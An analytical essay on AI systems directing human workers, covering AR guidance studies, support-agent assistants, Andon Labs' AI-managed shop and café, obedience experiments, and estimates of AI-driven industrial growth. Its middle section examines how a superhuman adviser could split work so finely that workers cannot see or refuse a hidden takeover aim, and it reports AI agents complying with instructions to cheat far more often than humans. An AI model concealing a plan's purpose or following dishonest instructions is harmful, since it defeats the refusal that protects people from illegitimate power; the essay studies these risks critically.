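An augmented-reality headset lays pictures and arrows over what the wearer sees, so it can show which part to pick up next and where it goes. In *Augmenting Learning with Augmented Reality* (2023), 20 engineering students used ordinary tools to assemble the fuel module of a marine engine. One group followed instructions in a headset and the other followed instructions on paper. Each student assembled the module three times on separate days, then once more a few days later with the other kind of instructions.

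Students using the headset made 31% to 84% fewer errors than those using paper. Both groups took about the same time, partly because the headset was new to the students and had technical problems.

Errors matter more in an engine than in a parcel, so the gain in accuracy is useful even without extra speed. But the students with paper instructions also assembled the module, so the headset improved accuracy at a job students could already do. As engineering students, they presumably knew how to use basic tools. The trial doesn't show that the headset would let someone without that background, such as a shop assistant, build an engine.

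Step-by-step guidance can also help people who know the job well. In Eversberg and Lambrecht's *Evaluating Digital Work Instructions with Augmented Reality versus Paper-based Documents* (2023), ten experienced metalworkers carried out a familiar repair on turbine blades. With the digital instructions, they finished 21% faster than with their usual paper documents and rated the workload 26% lower. The guidance probably helped because the repair depends on the particular blade, and metalworkers can't know from experience what is wrong with a blade they have never seen.

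Whether people learn much from such guidance is less clear. According to *Augmented Reality Applied to LEGO Construction* (2019), people who trained with projected instructions were slower and less accurate at recall 24 hours later than people who had a personal trainer. This matters little if workers can wear the headset every day, but more if they have to cope when it fails, or if the skill is one that a trainer teaches by watching and correcting.

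### Answering customers' questions

The best-known study of a language model advising people at work is *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It covered 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company, many of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The agents could use a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet.

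Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34% for new and less skilled agents and close to zero for the most skilled. Agents who followed more of the suggestions gained more. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), which reviews the study, notes that customers were also more positive and fewer agents quit. AI suggestions to taxi drivers in Yokohama also helped the weakest drivers most, but the gains were much smaller.

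A 34% gain is good evidence that advice can bring a novice partway to an expert's level. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the assistant seems to have done this by passing on what the better agents already did. That works when thousands of customers have similar problems and some agents already solve them well. The first crew to build a new kind of reactor has no better crew to learn from. A superhuman adviser might work out the right method by itself, but this study is not evidence that it could.

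*Generative AI in Action* reports a less favorable result from a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. The AI improved the conversations but not how well agents resolved customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. Resolution may not have improved because advice can help only with what the agent controls, and an agent at an online retailer often can't solve a problem, such as a lost parcel, by talking to the customer.

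### Building a team of strangers

Support agents mostly work alone, so these studies can't show whether software can coordinate people whose jobs depend on one another. Crowdsourcing platforms avoid the need for such coordination by splitting a job into small independent tasks, such as labeling one photograph, and handing these out to strangers online. Bernstein (2017), a Stanford computer scientist, argued in a talk that this splitting makes crowdsourcing powerful but also keeps it from achieving complex, open-ended goals.

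Nobody can list all the tasks in a design project in advance, because a change to one part alters the work on the others. If every part can affect every other, a design with five parts has 10 pairs to check, and one with 50 has 1,225.

Bernstein, Melissa Valentine and their colleagues tried organizing online workers more like a company, in what they called "flash organizations". Their software recruited experts from a freelance marketplace into roles and teams, and members could change the structure and tasks as the work went on. The researchers tested it on three projects: an app for ambulance crews to send patient information ahead to the hospital, a web application for planning workshops, and a storytelling card game, which the team designed and had manufactured. All three flash organizations finished their projects, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing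 software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*.

This is encouraging evidence that software can bring strangers together quickly around a new goal. However, the software did not tell designers how to design or programmers what to type. A person led each organization, and the members already had the skills. The software did for experts roughly what dispatch does for drivers, and it also tracked who was responsible for what. With only three projects and no comparison group, we can't tell whether an ordinary team would have done better. Two of the three projects also produced only software, which is easy to change after a mistake.

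The flash organizations suggest that a superhuman adviser could avoid the problem of teaching novices by finding people who can already do the work. This works only if enough of those people exist and are available.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of whether a language model can help beginners do difficult manual work took place in a biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

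Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out that chatbots cut the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or that they raised it about two and a half times. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that access to a good adviser quickly makes a beginner competent at complicated physical work, at least with the models of that time.

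It is weaker evidence about direction, because the chatbots answered questions when asked, while a system like the one in *Manna* would have watched each person and told her what to do next. The time was also short. Thirty-nine four-hour sessions come to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and few people would expect to master a skilled trade in a month, even with an excellent teacher.

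### A shop and a café with AI managers

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models on real-world jobs, opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and put a language model in charge of each. The models, called Luna at the shop and Mona at the café, depend on people for all physical work. This makes them closer than warehouse software to an adviser that has to run a whole enterprise through other people.

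The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and commissioned a mural. It also hired the staff, sometimes after a single phone call of 5 to 15 minutes. It follows events through security cameras and sends instructions over Slack. *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna generated, cites tinned seafood orders and work schedule changes as examples of decisions that no human approved beforehand. When a checkout tool broke, though, Luna had to ask its human "Board" for help.

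Reports differ on which model was running the shop. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the Japanese site TechFeed, summarizing an article in The Decoder, says Claude Opus 4.8 was in use in August. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, shows a screen in the shop with the name of a newer, stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2. The café started on Google's Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), and Google has also since released a stronger model. Most of the mistakes below therefore come from models that are no longer the best available.

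Mona's most visible mistakes were in purchasing. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account of Mona's first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

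In San Francisco, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on the shop floor. It also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan to paint the storefront, apparently because of a mistake in a location menu.

Staff also corrected some of the scheduling. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Luna decided not to staff the shop as planned for a busy weekend, then changed its decision after discussing it with the team. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

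People can catch such mistakes only if they have the power to act. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry department tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop wasn't authorized to accept cash, a card or a payment app. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks over failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and eventually received two mugs, both broken.

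### The lateness policy

Luna's first dismissal of an employee, in August, drew far more attention than the eggs did. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented it as an early glimpse of what an AI boss could be like. The details suggest that Luna barely enforced anything.

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired the worker. The handbook said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness would bring dismissal. The worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but did not apply its own rule.

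Andon Labs eventually told Luna to check the handbook and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended a formal warning. An Andon Labs staff member told it that the worker had already received warnings, and after more prompting it agreed to dismissal, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. A person then reviewed the decision and told the worker. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

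Andon Labs noticed the problem that led to the dismissal, supplied the missing history, pressed for a decision and carried it out. It also legally employs everyone at the shop, guarantees their wages and works out what to pay them when Luna cancels a shift. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports a narrower role, in which the company says it overrules its AI managers only when a decision is illegal or unethical. The dismissal shows that a language model can take part in such a decision, but it is poor evidence that one could run a workforce alone.

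The shop also offers some evidence of what happens when software gives instructions without enforcing them. One employee quoted in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) called the job "the easiest job I've ever had" and Luna "a damn near non-entity". His main worry was that Luna wasn't making the shop any money. Others found having an AI manager unpleasant in itself.

The employee was right about the money. The shop lost almost $40,000 in its first five months, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which cites TIME. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running the model equal or exceed the café's takings.

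These losses are weaker evidence about AI management than the individual mistakes are. Many new shops and cafés with human managers also lose money, and Andon Labs didn't open a human-managed shop for comparison. The company says it never expected the San Francisco shop to make a profit.

### Instructions, sensors and practice

Most of the failures at the shop and the café came from poor instructions. Luna wrote the attendance rule and formally recorded some late arrivals, but did not connect the two. The staff could easily have followed a better schedule or a more sensible order for napkins. A stronger model with a reliable memory should avoid most of these mistakes.

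An earlier experiment, in which Andon Labs and Anthropic had a model run a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, provides some evidence for this. The shop lost money at first, and staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. The Next Web reports that the weeks with losses largely disappeared after the model was upgraded and given tools for tracking stock and customers. The model remained naive about contracts and impostors, so better planning did not fully protect it from people trying to exploit it.

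Missing sensors caused fewer failures. When Mona applied for a permit to put seats outside the café, it submitted a sketch of the street, which it could not see, and the police sent the application back. This local knowledge was easy to pass on, because a barista with a phone could have photographed the street in a minute and had no reason to withhold the information. Missing information also partly explains the eggs, if Mona had no list of the kitchen's equipment, but suggesting the oven afterwards was simply bad advice.

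Augmented reality has a harder sensing problem. *Augmented Reality Applied to LEGO Construction* cites a study in which a headset's virtual objects did not line up with the real parts. Even a correct plan is of little use if the arrow points to the wrong bolt, and novices are the least likely to notice the error.

The visit from the two mug buyers fits neither explanation. The employee could see the customers and the mugs, and he knew how to take cash. He lacked permission, which a rule for what to do when the software was down would have given him.

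The most likely obstacle in the laboratory is a lack of practiced skill, but the completion rates alone can't show whether novices failed for that reason or because their instructions were poor. A trial could test this by having an expert watch some of the novices and instruct them as they work. If they still failed, better advice from a machine probably wouldn't have helped them either.

Where practice is the obstacle, good direction can shorten it but probably not remove it. Suppose a welder needs 1,000 hours of practice, or 25 weeks of full-time work, to make joints that a power station can rely on. An adviser that watched and corrected every weld might halve that time, but the power station would still have to wait about 12 weeks for its new welders. In the meantime, the adviser could rearrange the work so that the existing welders only welded, while novices did the cutting, carrying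 and cleaning. The gain would depend on how much time the existing welders now spend on other tasks.

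## Will people carry out instructions whose purpose is hidden or wrong?

Workers who are well paid and have every skill a plan requires may still refuse to work if they object to its purpose. Rulers have always depended on people willing to work for them. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote that no government has ever rested on violence alone, because even a dictator who rules by torture needs secret police and informers. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes a passage in which she says that only robot soldiers could change this. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* similarly argues that if governments replaced officials and soldiers with AI, nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order or to carry it out as slowly as possible.

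A superhuman adviser would still need people, so this check should survive in some form. It worked at least partly in South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. Some commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Others obeyed, and The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between 9 and 18 years in prison for sending troops to the National Assembly and the election commission and organizing teams to arrest politicians. Yoon's attempt still failed, partly because parliament voted against it within hours, so refusal can matter even when many people obey.

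The South Korean commanders could see what their orders were for. The worry about a superhuman adviser is that it might give each person one small, innocent-looking task, so that hardly anyone had a reason to refuse. That argument has four premises:

1. A planner can divide the work so finely that no worker sees the whole.
2. The separate tasks don't reveal the aim.
3. Workers don't compare notes and piece the aim together.
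4. Workers who suspect the aim carry out their tasks anyway.

The argument can hold even if its premises are only partly true. The plan is at risk only if enough people work out its aim and enough of them then stop work or tell someone. Hiding the aim would be unnecessary if nearly everyone would comply knowing it, and nobody could object to the aim if nobody could work it out.

### Labeling images for the Pentagon

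A real project has tested the first three premises on a small scale. In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video. Such software learns from images that people have labeled. That October, Google sent satellite images and labeling instructions to CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing company later called Figure Eight. Crowdsourcing sites like this one pay as little as $1 an hour, according to The Intercept (2019).

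Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, told The Intercept that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. Figure Eight let its customers choose whether to show their names, and most didn't. A former worker said that people usually got a reason for a task, such as helping machines recognize a product, but not the name of the company that would receive the data. The firm also had people label images for driverless cars, and drawing a box around a truck is much the same job for that purpose as for a military one.

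The labelers' ignorance didn't keep the project secret, because other people knew about it. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's role and reported the concerns of anonymous Google employees (Fortune, 2018). The next month Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received a petition with more than 3,100 signatures, according to TechSpot's *Low-paid workers unknowingly helped Google build controversial AI for military drones*. Several employees resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew its work on Maven. Even these employees had incomplete information. Executives had told them the contract was worth $9 million, but internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million.

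Gizmodo later contrasted the relatively wealthy employees who protested with the poorer gig workers who could not know what they were building. The gig workers might not have objected even if they had known. Pleskow said he was unaware of any discontent among them after the news came out, but as an account executive he might not have heard about it, and people who need the money may keep quiet. The employees' protest did not end Project Maven, which continued with other contractors.

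Google needed its own engineers to build the Maven system and improve the labelers' guidelines, so knowledge of the project presumably spread among people with the security and standing to protest. A superhuman adviser that designed the system and wrote the guidelines itself would need far fewer such people. It could therefore do without much of the group that exposed Maven, though its owner would still need someone to sign contracts and pay the workers.

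### How much can a planner hide?

Image labeling is easy to divide, but complex projects are not, as Bernstein argued. People who fit the parts together learn what the parts are for. Physical work is also harder to disguise. A steelworker may never know whether a plate will go into a bridge or a tank, but the people who assemble the tank will. Troops who enter a parliament know where they are. Concealment therefore seems most useful early in a plan and least useful near the end, when a refusal might do the most to stop it.

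Hiding the aim would also make the adviser's instructions less reliable. Workers who know what a job is for can spot mistakes and fill in missing details, and planners get much of their local knowledge this way. A false purpose would be little better than none. If the owner wants a bunker but the crew believes it is building a grain store, the crew may suggest thinner walls. The adviser would have to reject a sensible suggestion without giving the real reason, which might make the crew suspicious.

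Keeping workers apart is difficult too. Amazon's warehouse workers and Uber's drivers receive individual instructions, but they found one another on internet forums, where they compared rates and fares that affected all of them directly. A hidden aim is harder to discover by comparing notes because nobody knows what to look for. Figure Eight's workers also received individual instructions, but they lived in countries as far apart as Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, and The Intercept describes few opportunities for them to question what companies were doing.

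On the other hand, a single person can expose a plan. If 1,000 workers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of working out the aim and telling a journalist, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Giving each person a tenth as much of the work might cut each one's chance of guessing the aim to 1 in 10,000, but it would take ten times as many people, so the probability that at least one of them guesses it would still be 63%. Dividing the work further helps the planner only if each person's chance falls by a larger factor than the number of people grows. Exposure may not stop the plan, since one worker's story may be wrong or sound absurd. But Forethought argues that takeovers typically need secrecy because too many people would oppose them if they knew.

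### Obedience when the harm is visible

Some famous evidence supports the fourth premise, that suspicious workers comply anyway. In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The volunteers didn't know the shocks were fake. In the original version, 65% of them continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

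Milgram then varied the conditions. According to the summary in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a paper on chatbot design, about 40% of participants obeyed fully when the victim was in the same room, about 20% when the experimenter left, and only about 10% when two other participants, secretly working for Milgram, refused to go on. When two experimenters disagreed, almost nobody obeyed. In a more recent experiment by Dolinski, with 40 people in each of four conditions, the experimenter's presence again increased obedience and the victim's presence reduced it.

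Software direction would change several of these conditions. Workers who each do a small part of a job rarely meet whoever it harms, which should make them more obedient, but instructions from a screen or headset should be easier to disobey than those from a person standing behind them. Working alone, they would also not see anyone else refuse. Contact between workers could therefore matter even when they learn nothing new about the job's purpose, because people who already have doubts may need to see that others share them.

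### Do people obey an AI as readily as a person?

People seem to follow unethical instructions less often from an AI supervisor than from a human one. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) found this consistently across four experiments with a total of 1,701 people, including one experiment with money at stake. This was partly because people saw the AI as having less of a mind. The result also depended on people's age and their general tendency to comply without dissent.

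People may resist a machine's unethical instructions because they take machines less seriously, rather than because they hold machines to stricter moral standards. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found the same reluctance toward good advice. In the first of their six experiments, 180 people imagined being junior employees and stated how many weekend hours a year they would volunteer for environmental work. A supervisor then recommended 416 hours. On average, people moved 67% of the way from their first answer to the recommended figure when the supervisor was human, but only 34% when it was an algorithm. The difference was 0.30 standard deviations, and a second experiment, about walking for charity, found 0.36. Gaps of that size mean that the average person under a human supervisor complies more than about 62% to 64% of people under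 an AI supervisor. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to people worrying less about what an AI thinks of them.

People also did less work for a robot than for a human when the task was dull and had no moral content. SWPS University in Poland describes an experiment in which a human or a humanoid robot told people to change the extensions of computer files, and urged them on when they paused for more than ten seconds. The human was fully obeyed by 75% of participants and the robot by 63%. Those under the robot changed 37% fewer files.

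Two other experiments found no difference between instructions from an AI and from a person. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed each of 977 Americans 20 coins worth 10 cents each, which disappeared one per second. Participants could stop the loss at any time and keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait for a signal, which came after 12 seconds. Following the rule cost them $1.20 and helped nobody. Even so, 64.3% followed it when they learned that ChatGPT had chosen it, and 63.9% when another participant had. This is strong evidence that people will follow a pointless rule from an AI, but the human in the comparison was a stranger with no authority, and breaking the rule would have harmed no one.

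*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes the closest test of harmful orders, a milder version of Milgram's experiment that stopped at the tenth button, or 150 volts. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of 20 people pressed every button when a professor gave the orders, and 18 of 20 did so for a robot. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points or more. The participants may also have been obeying the university that put the robot there.

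| Study | Instruction | From a human | From an AI or robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, first experiment | Volunteer more hours (imagined) | 67% of the way to the recommendation | 34% of the way |
| SWPS University | Change file extensions | 75% obeyed | 63% obeyed |
| Suri and colleagues | Wait for a signal, at a cost | 63.9% obeyed | 64.3% obeyed |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Give electric shocks | 90% obeyed | 90% obeyed |

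People may be more willing to accept wrongful advice when it benefits them. The Decoder's *Study: Can AI manipulate people?* describes a dice game in which advice written by GPT-2, an early language model, tempted people to be dishonest even when they knew an AI had written it.

### When a person passes on the advice

Any reluctance to obey a machine would matter little if a human leader gave the orders and the AI only advised the leader. Workers might not know where the instructions came from, and Petrova (2026) reports in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* that people still follow harmful orders from a human authority figure, whether a man or a woman. Thinking of oneself as a subordinate may also have some effect. In *Feeling Obliged to Follow*, an experiment with 615 full-time employees, a reminder of their work role made those who readily accept hierarchy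 more likely to follow a questionable rule that benefited the organization.

A leader who passes on instructions has to find people willing to carry them out. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for human or AI agents, which reported dice rolls or taxable income on their behalf. When instructed to cheat as much as possible, human agents fully complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although they lost money by refusing. AI models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. At a compliance rate of 40%, a leader who needs 100 people for a wrongful task would have to ask 250, and the 150 who refused could tell others.

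The same experiments suggest that a leader might feel less responsible for what an AI plans. When people reported their own dice rolls, 95% were honest, but about 15% chose full honesty when they delegated the reports to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit. An owner who asked a superhuman adviser for victory and left the details to it could likewise avoid spelling out anything shameful.

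All of this evidence comes from situations with very little at stake. The dice game paid at most six cents a roll, and Xu's participants only imagined volunteering. Researchers can't ethically threaten people with prison or let them believe that they are helping to overthrow a government. Higher stakes could make people more likely to refuse because the harm is greater, or more likely to obey because they fear a worse punishment.

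South Korea's martial law is a real, high-stakes case, but people gave the orders and the aim was fairly plain. The prison sentences that followed should make future commanders more willing to refuse such orders, but they would not deter someone who had labeled a few photographs without knowing why.

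## Which limits would a superhuman adviser remove?

Time, bodies and equipment limit how much workers can produce, even when they willingly follow every instruction. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) still estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Measured gains from existing software range from zero to about 40%, so most of a tenfold gain would have to come from things this software doesn't do.

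### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, expect physical industry to grow in three stages once AI can do people's mental work. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally microscopic machines build things atom by atom. Directing people comes first because it needs only better thinking and can start without better robots. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones so the AI could watch and advise each of them in real time. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how a whole factory works, and coordinate large projects by adjusting the plan as conditions change.

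The estimate multiplies a factor of about 2 for more productive workers by about 3 for better-run organizations and about 2 for more people in manual jobs. The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. They call the work a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also expect the speed of adoption to depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

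The worker factor comes from studies of how much output varies among people doing mostly manual jobs within one firm. In one study, the standard deviation was 20% of average output, so a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times the average. In a similar study, such a worker produces 1.9 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good. To get the full factor of 2, direction would have to make the average worker at least as productive as that rare worker.

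An adviser could supply the know-how that explains part of the gap between workers, but not the strength, stamina and dexterity that also contribute to it. AI Navi, the taxi app in Yokohama, closed only 14% of the gap between the top and bottom thirds of drivers. If a much better adviser closed half the gap between the average worker and one who produces 1.6 times as much, average output would rise by 30%. That matches the top of the 15% to 30% range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for most experiments with general-purpose AI in real workplaces. The usual range in controlled studies is 20% to 60%.

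Worker productivity may not follow a bell curve. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong, a reader relays David Manheim's objection that a few workers may be many times better than the rest, in which case copying them would achieve far more. Benjamin Todd replied that studies usually find a bell curve, and that clearly lopsided distributions appear only in fairly elite knowledge work. Todd's answer seems right for most manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar cite a study in which a worker three standard deviations above the mean is worth 25 times the median, but that ratio seems implausible for bricklaying, where it would mean finishing a typical colleague's eight-hour day in under 20 minutes.

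### Good managers or good machines?

The factor of 3 for better-run organizations has the weakest support. Davidson and Hadshar base it on three papers on how much productivity varies between firms, which imply that a firm two standard deviations above the average, or about one firm in 44, is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. They chose two standard deviations instead of three because AI without advanced robots would be slow to improve a firm's equipment.

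This choice makes the factor smaller, but part of the remaining gap still comes from equipment. Suppose one bakery makes three times as many loaves per worker as another. If the difference comes from better scheduling of deliveries and shifts, an adviser could teach the slower bakery to do the same, but if it comes from using a continuous oven instead of loading trays by hand, the slower bakery needs a continuous oven. If management and equipment contribute equally, each accounts for a factor of about 1.7 (1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 3), and better advice would supply only the management factor. Davidson and Hadshar do not estimate the split.

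The factors may also overlap, in which case multiplying them counts the same gain twice. Some firms are more productive because they hire better workers. If a top firm's workers would be 1.25 times as productive as average anywhere, the firm itself accounts for only a factor of 2.4 (3 / 1.25). If a better delivery schedule saves a bricklayer a ten-minute wait for mortar, the AI in her headset can't save those ten minutes again.

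Davidson and Hadshar's factor of 2 for more manual workers reflects extra labor rather than better direction. They assume that AI would take over much office work and that many of the displaced workers would move into physical jobs. Without this factor, their figures give a sixfold gain from direction itself. In a country where a quarter of workers do manual jobs, doubling that workforce would require a third of the others to switch, and where more than half already do manual jobs, doubling is impossible. Another reader on LessWrong points out that manual workers far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, and doubts that many office workers would prefer a manual job to unemployment or a basic income. The new manual workers would also need tools and workplaces.

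More cautious inputs give a much smaller result. If direction makes workers 1.3 times as productive and better management makes firms 1.7 times as productive, the combined gain is about 2.2 times. If the manual workforce also grows by half, output rises to about 3.3 times its starting level. These inputs are also guesses, but they don't require every worker and every firm to match the best. Davidson and Hadshar use a smaller figure in an appendix to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, where they assume that AI control would make industry double its physical capital 2 to 4 times as fast. In a footnote, they say a sixfold speedup seems "aggressive" because it is hard to build new factories quickly.

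Tenfold may also be too low, because a superhuman adviser might find methods that no worker or firm has ever used. In the comments on a copy of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its two writers apparently explains that the note assumes AI as capable as the best humans, "but nothing stronger". Replying to a reader, Davidson said that a superintelligence might, over some years, discover new ways of organizing companies that raise output more than a hundredfold. He thought the gain at a given level of technology was otherwise capped, because there are only so many people to direct.

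### Hands for an AI

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas about AI's effect on the economy have influenced many people in the field, described something similar on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He thinks hands would be the scarcest resource once AI could do the thinking. Robot hands are expensive, but billions of people have hands that they use for only part of the day. An untrained worker could wear a headset connected to a smartphone, and an AI would see what she saw and coach her movements better than any human teacher could. Shulman said that someone on very low wages could become very productive by "just being the hands for an AI".

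Shulman suggests that raising workers around the world to the productivity of those in rich countries might multiply output by five or ten. He calls this view naive because it ignores the delay in building new tools for them. The delay matters a lot, since a laborer with a shovel and excellent advice still moves far less earth than one with an excavator. Shulman also bases the comparison on incomes, about $10,000 a year for the average person in the world and over $100,000 for skilled workers in rich countries, which depend on local prices and equipment as well as skill.

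The potential gain is also smallest in rich countries, where the adviser is most likely to be built. Such a country would already have many of the tools, roads and trained workers that account for the difference. It could use the adviser to direct workers abroad, but it would then depend on foreign governments and factories, which a rival might influence.

Shulman expects this stage to be short. On the podcast, he describes AI-directed workers converting car factories to make robots, which then replace the workers. He compares this to American industry in the Second World War, which took several years to convert to military production, and thinks superhuman management would make the conversion faster. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he mentions the management of human workers only in passing and describes people as the bottleneck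 on physical industry. So even with very high expectations of AI direction, he regards people as a limit that robots would have to remove.

### How much time is there to save?

A simple model shows how much an adviser could gain without changing the method of work. Let *m* be the share of working time that goes into necessary physical work, such as lifting, cutting and fastening. The rest is waste: waiting, searching, unnecessary walking, and redoing mistakes. If perfect direction turns all the waste into useful work, and people handle each item as fast as before, output rises by a factor of

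1/*m*.

If *m* is 0.6, output rises by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. Not everyone will follow the instructions, though. If a share *c* of workers comply and the others carry on as before, the factor is

*c*/*m* + (1 − *c*).

With 70% compliance, it falls to 0.7 × 1.67 + 0.3, or 1.47.

| Share of time spent on necessary work (*m*) | Output if everyone complies | Output if 70% comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 times | 1.08 times |
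| 0.6 | 1.67 times | 1.47 times |
| 0.42 (Yokohama's taxi drivers) | 2.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 7.3 times |

The last column assumes that each person works independently. On an assembly line, one person who keeps to the old pace holds everyone up. If each product passes through three workers, and each has a 70% chance of complying, all three will comply on about 34% of lines (0.7³). Total output then rises by a factor of only 1.23.

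A tenfold gain requires an *m* of 0.1, a figure Shulman mentions. He says that a factory worker spends most of her time looking at things and deciding what to do, and he assumes for the sake of argument that hand motions make up about 10% of the work. The other 90% is probably not all waste, because although an AI could do the deciding, the worker still has to look at a bolt while she tightens it.

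Her hands also rest while she looks and thinks. If hand motions take up one hour of a ten-hour shift, a tenfold gain means ten hours of continuous hand motion. Amazon's pickers already get hurt at their current workload. If a person could safely use her hands for only half the shift, the gain would be at most fivefold (0.5/0.1), even if Shulman's figure were right.

### Changing the method

The ceiling of 1/*m* applies only while the product and the method stay the same. Suppose a worker takes ten minutes to assemble a pump. She spends six of them fastening 12 bolts, at 30 seconds each, and four waiting and looking for parts, so *m* is 0.6. Perfect direction eliminates the four minutes and raises her output by a factor of 1.67. If the adviser also redesigns the pump to need only two bolts, and she still takes 30 seconds per bolt, assembly takes one minute and her output is ten times what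 it was originally.

In general, if a new method divides the necessary work for each product by *k*, the gain is

*k*/*m*.

With *m* at 0.6, a tenfold gain needs a *k* of 6. The best argument that a superhuman adviser could multiply output is that the evidence from warehouses and taxis sets no upper limit on *k*. The management systems used there mostly find better ways to do a job that somebody else designed.

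In a famous precedent, Ford's moving assembly line cut the time to assemble a car's chassis from about 12 hours to an hour and a half, a factor of eight, starting in 1913. Ford's engineers did this by dividing the job into small steps and bringing the car to the worker, not by making workers eight times as skilled. The steelmakers and glassmakers who supplied the factory didn't match that gain that year, so the gain for the whole car was much smaller.

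The redesigned pump raises the same difficulty. Someone has to make new molds for the casing, test whether two bolts hold under pressure, and supply ten times as many casings. The hundredfold gain that Davidson thought possible would need a *k* of 60, or a pump that can be assembled in six seconds. Organizing people with hand tools better could hardly achieve that. It would take machines, and the adviser's owner would have to wait for people to build them.

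### Five sources of limits

The obstacles that workers and employers have met under software direction come from five sources, and better advice affects each of them differently.

| Source of the limit | Example | What better advice would do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak software | Peru's program gave complex cases to inexperienced analysts | Remove most of it |
| Missing sensors | Mona had to draw a street it could not see | Remove much of it, if people carry cameras and report honestly |
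| Human bodies | Amazon's pickers strained their backs and shoulders | Ease it |
| Conflicting interests | Amazon managers kept spare staff to protect their own output | Ease it, if the owner is willing to pay |
| Physical equipment | Three-quarters of American trucks had no advanced on-board computer | Leave it until people build more equipment |

A superhuman adviser would hardly ever produce a bad schedule from good data, so it would remove most of the failures that come from weak software. It could also help people install and learn new systems, which might shorten delays like the years trucking firms took to benefit from their computers.

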